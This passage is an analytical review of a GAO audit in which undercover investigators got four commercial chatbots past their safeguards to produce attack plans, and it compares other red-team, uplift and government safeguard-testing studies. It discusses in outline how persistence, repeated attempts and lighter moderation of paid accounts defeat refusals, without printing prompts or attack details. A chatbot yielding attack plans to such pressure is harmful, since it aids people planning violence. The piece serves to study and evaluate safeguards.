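The investigators found mistakes in the plans. Mascaro reports that one chatbot's map had roads in the wrong places, and that in another case high walls would make it hard to see the targets. The map was probably Platform D's, since GAO's list of exhibits includes a map only for that platform.

GAO deserves credit for visiting the sites and publishing the errors it found in two of the four plans. But those errors also raise doubt about the technical instructions, which nobody could check on site. The instructions may contain mistakes too, and an expert would have to find them by reading.

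The instructions could still have a much lower error rate than the map. Chatbots are often bad at drawing accurate maps, but much better at repeating technical material that appears many times in their training data.

GAO evidently thought that the plans met its standard despite the errors. This is easy to accept for the misplaced roads, because anyone who compared the chatbot's map with an ordinary one would notice the mistake. The walls are a bigger problem, because correcting the map doesn't remove them. The plan itself might have to change, and it would then be partly the work of whoever changed it. But GAO found only that the walls would make the targets difficult to see, and its standard allows for some difficulty.

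Whether such a plan is viable again depends on the user's skill, which GAO's definition doesn't take into account. A capable attacker would catch most mistakes but has the least need of a chatbot. The less skilled people GAO worries about need one most but are more likely to miss mistakes, especially in technical instructions, where errors aren't obvious to a beginner. They can ask the chatbot to correct an error only if they notice it.

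The errors matter much less for judging the safeguards, which are meant to stop a chatbot from helping with an attack at all and so fail even if the help it gives is poor. Lichtenberg quotes Kevin Walsh as saying, "We got the nefarious information that we were after." Walsh concluded that the safeguards hadn't worked in this case.

### Accuracy, sufficiency and novelty

News coverage tends to conflate three claims about the chatbots' information: that it was accurate, that it was sufficient for an attack, and that it was new. ABC News, for example, writes that investigators verified the "accuracy" of the platforms' instructions, but the word in GAO's summary is "viability". The two can differ, just as directions to a railway station can get one street name wrong and still bring a traveler there, or be correct in every detail but stop halfway.

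GAO's evidence only partly shows that the plans were accurate. The investigators and experts checked what they safely could and found that some of it was wrong. The plans could fairly be called accurate enough for GAO's purpose, though not entirely accurate.

GAO claims more firmly that the information was sufficient, answering yes for every platform in its table. Its wording is weaker elsewhere. The summary opens with "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor", and information can assist someone without being nearly enough. GAO mixes the two ideas in a passage of the full report quoted by ABC News, where it writes that a platform gave "enough information that could help" an attacker avoid detection and make a very large bomb. This leaves unclear whether the attacker would need more information.

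Even with a plan that contains all the necessary information, an attacker needs money, some practical skill and the will to go through with it. GAO's investigators didn't have to show that they had any of these, so the "yes" in the table is best read as a judgment that a lack of knowledge probably wouldn't stop someone.

GAO's overall conclusion is milder than its table. The agency writes that the technology in its current state "can potentially be dangerous" and that its misuse is "a growing risk to national and economic security", as Mascaro quotes it. The four plans clearly support the first claim, even with their errors. The risk may well be growing, but the plans don't show that, because GAO didn't run the same test on older chatbots.

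GAO concluded that the plans were not novel, which fits the way it checked them. When investigators confirmed a statement through research, they found it in another source, so it was already available to anyone with access to that source. If a chatbot had come up with a new technical idea, GAO would have had no source to compare it with and would have had to trust an expert's opinion or run a test that might have been unsafe.

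The plans were new in a narrower sense, since presumably nobody had published the same combination of place, method and timing before. GAO calls combining information this way synthesis, and it may be more useful than a new fact to someone who doesn't know where to start. Its usefulness depends partly on whether a search engine would have worked as well. The expert interviews can't settle that, because the same plan would be just as viable if someone had spent a month researching it in a library.

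## What the companies objected to, and what one test per chatbot can show

All four companies answered in letters that GAO prints as appendices. Raw Story reports that they conceded GAO's basic finding that users can extract dangerous information from their products. They objected to how GAO ran the tests and to what readers might conclude from them.

### The missing control group

The companies argued that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have turned up the same material. Raw Story, relaying a report by MS NOW, attributes this argument to the companies as a group and doesn't say which company's letter it comes from.

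A control group here would be people given the same task and the same 12 hours, but only a search engine. Experts would judge both sets of plans without knowing where each came from. The chatbot's uplift would be the share of chatbot sessions that end in a viable plan minus the share of search-only sessions that do. In GAO's tests, the first share was four out of four. Without the second share, that result is equally consistent with an uplift of zero on this measure, if people using only a search engine would also have produced four viable plans out of four, and an uplift of 100 percentage points, if they would have produced none.

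A control group of four search-only sessions might have been enough. If all four had failed while the four chatbot sessions succeeded, the probability of that result by chance would have been 1 in 70, or about 1.4 percent, because there are 70 ways to choose which four of eight sessions succeed. That meets the usual standard of less than 1 in 20. But if even one search-only session had succeeded, the probability would have risen to 4 in 56, or about 7 percent, and the comparison would have been inconclusive. GAO would also have needed new people for the search-only sessions, because investigators who had already read a chatbot's plan would know what to search for. And because major search engines now put AI-written answers above their links, GAO would have had to decide whether those answers counted as search.

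Senator Hassan told reporters that the information the testers got "could be deadly in the hands of a terrorist", according to ABC News. That would be true wherever a terrorist found it, so it doesn't answer the companies' objection. GAO concedes that the information wasn't new.

The objection that the material is already public is sound when applied to uplift, the added help a chatbot gives an attacker. But it doesn't defend the safeguards, which are meant to block such answers even if a search engine would return the same material. None of the four companies allows these answers, though any of them could if it considered the material harmless because it is public.

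### "Hours, rather than weeks or months"

GAO comes closest to claiming uplift on its web page, where it contrasts hours with a chatbot with weeks or months without one. It gives no measurement for the "weeks or months" there or in its summary, so the figure looks like an estimate by an expert or by the auditors themselves.

All three people took "weeks or months", so the size of the gap depends heavily on how many hours a week they worked. Two full-time weeks come to 80 hours, nearly 7 times GAO's limit of 12 hours. Eight full-time weeks come to 320 hours, nearly 27 times the limit. But someone who reads for an hour every evening for two weeks puts in only 14 hours, barely more than 12. Since 12 hours is an upper limit, the chatbots' real advantage could be larger in each case, but the comparison can't establish whether it is large or small.

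The two times being compared may also cover different people and different amounts of work. GAO's hours are for federal investigators who knew how to get past safeguards. If the weeks or months are for an untrained beginner, part of the difference comes from the person, not the chatbot. The 12 hours also seem to exclude GAO's later checks through experts and site visits, whereas someone working from books and websites would probably check facts along the way.

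Chatbots probably save some time, since that is why people use them for ordinary research. Faster planning could matter, because it leaves an angry person less time to cool off and gives friends or the police less time to notice. But a chatbot can't do much to shorten the time it takes to buy things or to practice, and would-be attackers are often caught at those stages. GAO's report would have been easier to defend if it had given the 12 hours and left out the comparison.

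### Models that the companies have since changed

Google told GAO that the tests had used earlier models. OpenAI told ABC News, in a statement Lichtenberg quotes, that the testing "took place months ago on an older version of ChatGPT". All four companies said their products had improved since the tests.

Kevin Walsh told reporters that the companies "assure us that this is an area of concern and ongoing research", but that the technology can be dangerous "in its current state". GAO makes the same argument in the report, where it says it expects the companies to keep refining their safeguards.

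The companies are right that the results describe their services as they were in spring 2026. The results don't show that the current versions would produce the same plan. But OpenAI's and Google's statements don't suggest that GAO deliberately chose outdated models. Any audit that takes months to check and publish will describe software that the companies have since changed. If that were enough to dismiss the findings, every outside audit of a chatbot could be dismissed for the same reason.

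GAO also goes slightly beyond its evidence when it writes "in its current state", because it assumes that the changes since spring haven't fixed the problem. The assumption is reasonable. Lichtenberg notes that GAO cites a June statement in which Anthropic said that every safeguard used in the industry can be bypassed, and a company would be unlikely to say that if it believed its latest update had solved the problem. But the statement is about safeguards in general, so it can't replace a second test.

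The companies have described steps but not their results. A company that has GAO's prompts could run them again on its newest model and count the harmful answers. This would be easy, but it would probably overstate the improvement, because the investigators chose each prompt in response to what the old model had just written. A live tester would choose different prompts for the new model, so a fair retest needs people who can adapt their prompts to its answers.

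Newer models can also be more capable. A new version might refuse twice as often but give a better plan when it doesn't refuse, which would make it safer with casual users and possibly more dangerous with persistent ones.

### SpaceXAI's paid account

SpaceXAI pointed out that GAO had used a paid US account. It said that such accounts carry a "lower risk profile" and that different moderation rules apply to them.

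The reason for such a rule is that paying customers have usually given the company a card number, which makes them easier to trace, and most people who intend to misuse a service would rather not give one. If paying users cause less trouble on average, a company can moderate them more lightly and annoy fewer honest customers with false alarms.

But a group's low average risk is little evidence about someone who joined it on purpose. Anyone who learns that paid accounts get lighter moderation can buy a subscription for far less than an attack would cost. The "US" part helps SpaceXAI's argument even less, because a person planning an attack in an American city may well live in the United States. GAO set out to examine commercially available AI, which includes paid accounts.

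The objection limits what the Grok result covers. A free or foreign account might have met stricter moderation, and GAO's single session can't show whether the investigators would have got past it. The results for the other three services also depend on the type of account GAO used. If the account types differed, that is another reason not to compare the chatbots.

SpaceXAI's defense comes close to an admission. The company says its rules for Grok treat some customers as safer than others, and GAO's investigators were in the safer group when they got an attack plan.

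### Findings that Anthropic could not verify

Anthropic wrote that it could not verify GAO's findings, according to Mascaro. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, which does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement.

Anthropic may not have asked, or may have asked only after writing its letter. It may also have received a description of the results without the details it needed. A company needs the account name or the exact prompts to find a session in its records, so a summary of the finished plan would not be enough. Even with a complete transcript, the company could confirm only that its chatbot had written the text. To confirm that the plan would work, it would have to repeat GAO's site visits and find its own experts.

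FedScoop reports that GAO discussed more than 300 prompts with one unnamed company. If that company was Anthropic, it presumably saw the conversations and was unsure whether the plan would work. If not, Anthropic may have seen much less.

The complaint is strong if GAO withheld the prompts, but weak if Anthropic never asked for them. The public accounts don't show which happened. The complaint isn't a denial, because Anthropic also wrote that it takes the finding seriously and doesn't dispute that "a determined tester can get harmful content" from an AI system. It reserves judgment on whether this happened as GAO describes.

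Like Anthropic, the public lacks the details, and it is less likely to get them. GAO could have answered the objection without publishing anything dangerous by letting an independent specialist read the transcripts in confidence and report whether they support the findings.

### What four successes out of four can show

Walsh's warning that the tests aren't a statistically significant sample is broadly right but imprecisely worded. Statisticians call a result significant when it would be unlikely if a particular assumption were true, so whether four successes out of four are significant depends on which assumption is being tested.

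If the safeguards held in 95 percent of sessions like GAO's, each session would have a 5 percent chance of producing a viable plan, and four independent sessions would all produce one with probability 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. GAO's result is therefore very strong evidence against a 95 percent rate, provided the sessions were independent. But if the safeguards held half the time, the probability of four viable plans would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent, which is low but not low enough to rule out that rate.

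Suppose the chance p that one session ends in a viable plan is the same for all four chatbots. The one-sided 95 percent lower bound on p is the value at which four successes in four sessions would happen 5 percent of the time. Solving p⁴ = 0.05 gives a lower bound of about 47 percent. For a single chatbot with one success in one session, the same method gives a lower bound of only 5 percent.

GAO published no such calculation. The table extends it to other numbers of sessions, always assuming that every session succeeds:

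| Successful sessions, with no failures | Lower bound on the chance of success | Where this applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | One chatbot in GAO's test |
| 2 | 22% | One scenario in GAO's test |
| 4 | 47% | GAO's whole test |
| 10 | 74% | Hypothetical |
| 29 | 90% | Hypothetical |
| 59 | 95% | Hypothetical |

The four chatbots surely differ in how likely they are to give way, so the 47 percent applies to the average of the four, each on the scenario it drew, and not to any one of them. If three gave way every time and the fourth only 1 time in 20, GAO would still see four successes in 5 percent of such tests. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about the four as a group than about Claude or Gemini alone.

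Independence is the more doubtful assumption. GAO used what it calls common techniques for getting past safeguards, and if one technique works on all four chatbots, the four successes are partly repeats of the same result. Investigators who worked on more than one chatbot would also have learned from the earlier sessions. At the extreme, if the sessions could only succeed or fail together, four successes would be no more evidence than one, and the lower bound for the group would drop from 47 percent to 5 percent. The right bound is probably somewhere between those figures.

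More sessions by the same team would narrow the range for p, but p would still be the chance for GAO's investigators, with their skills and patience. The chance could be quite different for a frightened teenager or a trained chemist, and GAO would have to sample users as well as sessions to estimate it for them.

### Why a high refusal rate doesn't stop a persistent tester

A tester who makes enough attempts will probably succeed at least once, even if each attempt has only a small chance of success. For example, if a chatbot refuses 95 percent of attempts, a tester who makes 40 independent attempts has about an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of succeeding at least once. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from GAO.

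The 87 percent figure assumes that each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success. Suppose instead that 5 percent of testers know a method that always works and the rest know only methods that never do. The average refusal rate is still 95 percent, but most testers would never succeed, however many times they tried. With the same refusal rate, the share of testers who succeed within 40 attempts is therefore 87 percent in the first example and 5 percent in the second. Researchers can tell these two kinds of chatbot apart only by letting testers keep trying, which is a strength of GAO's method.

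This also shows that a company might gain the most by limiting the number of attempts. If it locked the account after 10 attempts, the tester in the first example would have about a 40 percent chance of success (1 − 0.95¹⁰) instead of 87 percent. To get the same reduction without a lock, the company would have to cut the chance per attempt from 5 percent to about 1.3 percent. The lock works only if the user can't easily open another account, though Grok's paid subscribers would at least have to pay again.

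### Possible, but how often, and which is worst?

A single genuine success is enough to prove that something can happen, so GAO didn't need a large sample. It did need to record the tests honestly and judge soundly whether the plans would work. According to FedScoop, Walsh said that experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attacks would have an impact. If the experts were right, the tests prove that a determined user could get a viable attack plan from each of the four services in spring 2026.

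GAO concludes that its investigators "could have caused grave harm" if they had been malicious and carried out the plans. The evidence supports the conclusion that such harm is possible, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because only GAO's own investigators took part.

The tests also can't show which chatbot is the most dangerous. FedScoop reports that Anthropic disputed the comparison between the models, and it has the stronger argument here. The chatbots faced different scenarios, and even with identical tasks, one session each would have been far too few. Suppose one chatbot complies in 95 percent of sessions and another in 50 percent. If each were tested once, there would be about a 48 percent chance (0.95 × 0.5) that both would comply and look equally bad. By the usual standards for planning an experiment, GAO would need at least 15 sessions with each chatbot to have a good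 chance of detecting a difference that large.

These limits matter for what Congress does next. Raw Story reports that Hassan wants to block the release of models without adequate safeguards, which would require someone to define "adequate". If that means no tester may ever get a plan, all four services failed in the spring, and perhaps no useful chatbot could pass. If it allows a plan in, say, 1 session out of 10, the four would fail as a group, provided their sessions were reasonably independent. But GAO's test can't establish that any particular chatbot would fail, because one that just met this standard would still produce a plan in a single session 10 percent of the time.

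## How other tests of chatbots and dangerous requests were designed

GAO ran one session per chatbot and had no control group, so it couldn't measure how often a chatbot helps a would-be attacker or how much more help it gives than a search engine. Other testers have measured both, and government institutes working with the companies have studied which safeguards fail. Each of these designs lacks something that GAO's design had.

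### Scripted requests to ten chatbots

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the news channel CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025. The center published the results in March 2026 as *Killer Apps*. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the ten included ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but not Grok. The other seven were Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika.

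The testers used 18 scenarios, including school shootings and political assassinations. Engadget reports that they posed as 13-year-old boys, but Cueto, in *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*, writes only that the invented users included minors. Cueto's wording is probably safer, because Anthropic requires Claude's users to be at least 18.

In each scenario, the testers first posed as someone planning violence and then asked about weapons and places to target, according to a passage of the center's report reposted in Collecting My Thoughts' *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the prompts contained clues to the user's state of mind, such as racist language. A question about where a politician works looks harmless on its own, so the center was testing whether a chatbot would connect it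 with what the user had already said.

Cueto reports 720 scored responses. If the center divided them evenly among the 10 chatbots and 18 scenarios, each chatbot gave 72 responses, or 4 per scenario. The published percentages fit this. Meta AI's 97 percent, for example, would be 70 out of 72.

Eight of the ten chatbots assisted the user in more than half of their responses. ASIS reports that Perplexity did so in 100 percent and Meta AI in 97 percent, while My AI and Claude refused more than half the time. Claude discouraged the user from violence in 76 percent of its responses and was the only chatbot to do so consistently. Character.AI encouraged violence in 7 cases.

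Gizmodo called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigor. That is a fair warning about small differences between chatbots, especially since four answers in the same scenario aren't independent of each other. But the gap between the best and worst chatbots is too wide for chance to explain. If each scenario is counted only once, one chatbot might help in all 18 and another in 9. If the two were equally likely to help, all nine refusals would come from the second chatbot only about 1 time in 2,000.

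The center could therefore compare chatbots, which GAO couldn't, because it gave all ten the same scenarios and scored many responses from each.

### Why a chatbot can mostly refuse and still give GAO a plan

Claude refused most of the center's requests but gave GAO a viable attack plan a few months later. Both results are possible even if Claude's safeguards didn't change in between.

The center counted responses, while GAO looked at what the user had at the end. A chatbot that refused 3 of the 4 requests in every scenario would have an assistance rate of 25 percent, among the safest in the center's test, but the user would have received some help in all 18 scenarios. Another chatbot could have nearly the same rate by helping fully in four scenarios and refusing everything in the rest, so the rate alone can't distinguish the two.

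The center also had to treat ten chatbots alike to compare them fairly, so its testers presumably didn't spend hours trying to overcome each refusal. GAO's investigators did, using techniques for getting past safeguards. The center's invented users made their hostility fairly obvious, and a chatbot that recognizes an angry teenager may still miss a patient adult who is careful about what to reveal.

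In one respect, the center's test was easier to fail than GAO's, because a useful answer about a location or a weapon could count as assistance even though it was far from a complete plan. A high score on the center's test therefore doesn't mean that a chatbot would produce a plan an expert would call viable.

Which test is more realistic depends on the attacker. An impulsive 13-year-old is unlikely to work through hundreds of refusals, so the center's figures probably better reflect what that user would encounter. Someone who has already decided on an attack and has a weekend to spend on it is more like GAO's investigators.

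### Attack plans written with and without a chatbot

Neither test compared the chatbots with a search engine. In an uplift trial, researchers make that comparison by giving some novices a chatbot and others only ordinary internet sources.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial closest to GAO's work. Researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The trial used a language model that had not yet been released.

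Three groups of roughly 175 people made plans. One group planned for a six-hour day with a search engine, and another planned for the same time with the model. The third used a search engine on the first day, then came back for four hours to improve their plans with the model. This design let the researchers measure separately how much the model helped people start a plan and how much it helped them revise one. GAO's sessions probably mixed the two, since the investigators got a first answer and then refined it.

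At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorist or criminal operations graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. They scored its accuracy and completeness and estimated its chance of success. GAO's interviews included no such blind comparison. The researchers decided beforehand that uplift would count as "material" only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10 percent of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans.

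The model met that standard in one of the four domains. After the company trained it further and updated its content filters, the model no longer exceeded the threshold in a follow-up test.

The graders also rated between 19 and 69 percent of the model's instruction, depending on the domain, as equal to an expert's, yet material uplift appeared in only one domain. A specialist can therefore rate an answer highly even when it helps the user little more than a search engine would. GAO's experts saw only the chatbot plans, so they could not tell whether this was true of them.

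On average, the graders gave the model-assisted plans a 7 to 25 percent chance of getting as far as delivering the weapon or material, depending on the domain and the type of expert. Most of those plans presumably wouldn't have counted as viable under GAO's definition. GAO's experts weren't necessarily too generous, because the weapons in the trial are generally harder to make and its writers were novices with limited time. But a percentage from each of GAO's experts, instead of a yes-or-no verdict, would have told readers how far above the threshold for viability the four plans were.

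Such a trial requires many people. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants, and needed 67 experts for the grading. A company preparing a release may run a much smaller trial. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes one with 20 novices, some using a new model called Beam and others an existing one, Kimi K3. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85 percent of that group's total. Without that person, the group's total would have been only about 10 points, and the comparison with Beam would have been very different.

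The developers acknowledge that the result isn't statistically significant, but conclude that neither model gives novices material help. The low scores suggest that most participants were far from producing a good plan. But the trial compared the two models only with each other, so it can't show whether people would have done even worse with a search engine.

### From written answers to practical work

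Participants in these trials only had to complete written tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots also help people do laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

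Only four of the 77 chatbot users (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the main sequence of tasks. The difference isn't significant, but with so few successes, the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the chatbot group's completion rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate, so even a doubling is compatible with the data. The chatbot users did tend to get further through the individual steps.

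In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models had given wrong advice at important points. The 2026 models no longer make those mistakes. A lack of hands-on skill therefore explains less of the result than it first seemed to, and a new trial might find more uplift.

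The 2025 models had already made a large difference on written tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. The exact figure is uncertain because the study had only 57 participants and the researchers assigned only some of them at random. The longest tasks took up to 13 hours, close to GAO's limit of 12.

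A chatbot can thus help a great deal with written answers but much less with carrying out the task. GAO's test covered only written help, since its investigators obtained plans but carried none of them out. None of these other trials covered a conventional bombing or an attack on the grid with drones or firearms, so their results can't be assumed to apply to GAO's scenarios.

Uplift trials are a weak test of safeguards. Hong and colleagues used models with their safety filters switched off, which makes sense for measuring what a model could add, but an ordinary customer might not get the same answers. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. However, those participants were answering set test questions and hadn't told the chatbot that they wanted to hurt anyone.

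GAO measured roughly what the trials leave out, the chance that a user gets past a chatbot's safeguards. The added danger from a chatbot depends on both that chance and how much extra help the user then gets. If either is close to zero, so is the added danger. GAO has good evidence on how likely a skilled and patient user is to get past the safeguards, but almost none on how much extra help that user would get.

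### Government testers with the company's help

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests chatbots with the knowledge and help of the companies that make them. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does the same. These arrangements are voluntary. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the companies with providing tools and details of safeguards that aren't public.

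According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse with access to prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, and OpenAI's internal rules on what to block. The institute's testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, so they could see why a monitor had missed something. OpenAI also stopped its system from banning their accounts.

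Anthropic also gave testers versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, along with the scores its filters gave to individual messages, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Testers who can run the same request with and without a filter can see what the filter contributes. The unfiltered run serves as a control for testing the safeguards, but not for measuring how much the chatbot helps a user.

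GAO's investigators saw only what appeared on the screen, so they couldn't tell which layer of safeguards had worked or failed. AISI can often find out, and the company can then fix the fault and let AISI test again. OpenAI said it received more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses from the institute in 2025, during a period when the two teams met about once a week. After government testers found one fault, Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguard system instead of patching only that fault.

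With this much help, AISI's testers got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star. That is half of GAO's 12-hour limit. The times can't be used to compare the safeguards, because the subject was different and AISI's testers were experts in this work, but AISI's speed does make GAO's result less surprising.

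The special access also makes the test less like a real attack. OpenAI points out that real attackers wouldn't have these resources or be exempt from account bans. It says that by the end of the 2025 work, developing a method that worked on all kinds of biological requests took so many flagged attempts that monitoring would probably have caught the user, who would eventually have lost the account.

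That is plausible, but it wasn't tested, because the bans were switched off. A covert test can check whether the company notices in time. In GAO's sessions, at least one company locked an account, but only after the chatbot had supplied the information. This shows why "eventually" may be too late, but it doesn't refute OpenAI, because GAO tested other subjects and needed just one plan, while AISI was looking for methods that would work across many requests.

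A covert tester also sees the service as customers get it. A company that knows about a test can prepare for it or concentrate on the subjects it has agreed to examine. A service that protects well against biological misuse may not protect equally well against requests about bombs or the power grid.

AI companies can also stop cooperating with outside testers. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving AISI the usual early access, although AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from AISI until US authorities had examined them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

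A covert tester doesn't need the developer's permission, but can only test products that the public can buy. GAO's method wouldn't have worked on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to approved partners. Covert testers also have to wait until a product is released, when any customer could already exploit a dangerous fault.

| | GAO | Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN | Gupta and colleagues | AISI with OpenAI and Anthropic |
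|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Undercover federal investigators | Researchers posing as would-be attackers, including minors | Recruited non-experts | Government specialists |
| Access | Public services | Public services | An unreleased model or a search engine | Unreleased safeguards, unprotected models and internal data |
| Number of trials | 4 sessions, one per chatbot | 720 scored responses from 10 chatbots | 527 participants | Repeated rounds, with no fixed number |
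| Control group | No | No | Yes, with a search engine only | No, but testers can compare protected and unprotected versions |
| What the test measures | Whether a persistent user can get a viable plan | How often each chatbot helps | How much the model adds to search | Which safeguards fail and whether repairs work |
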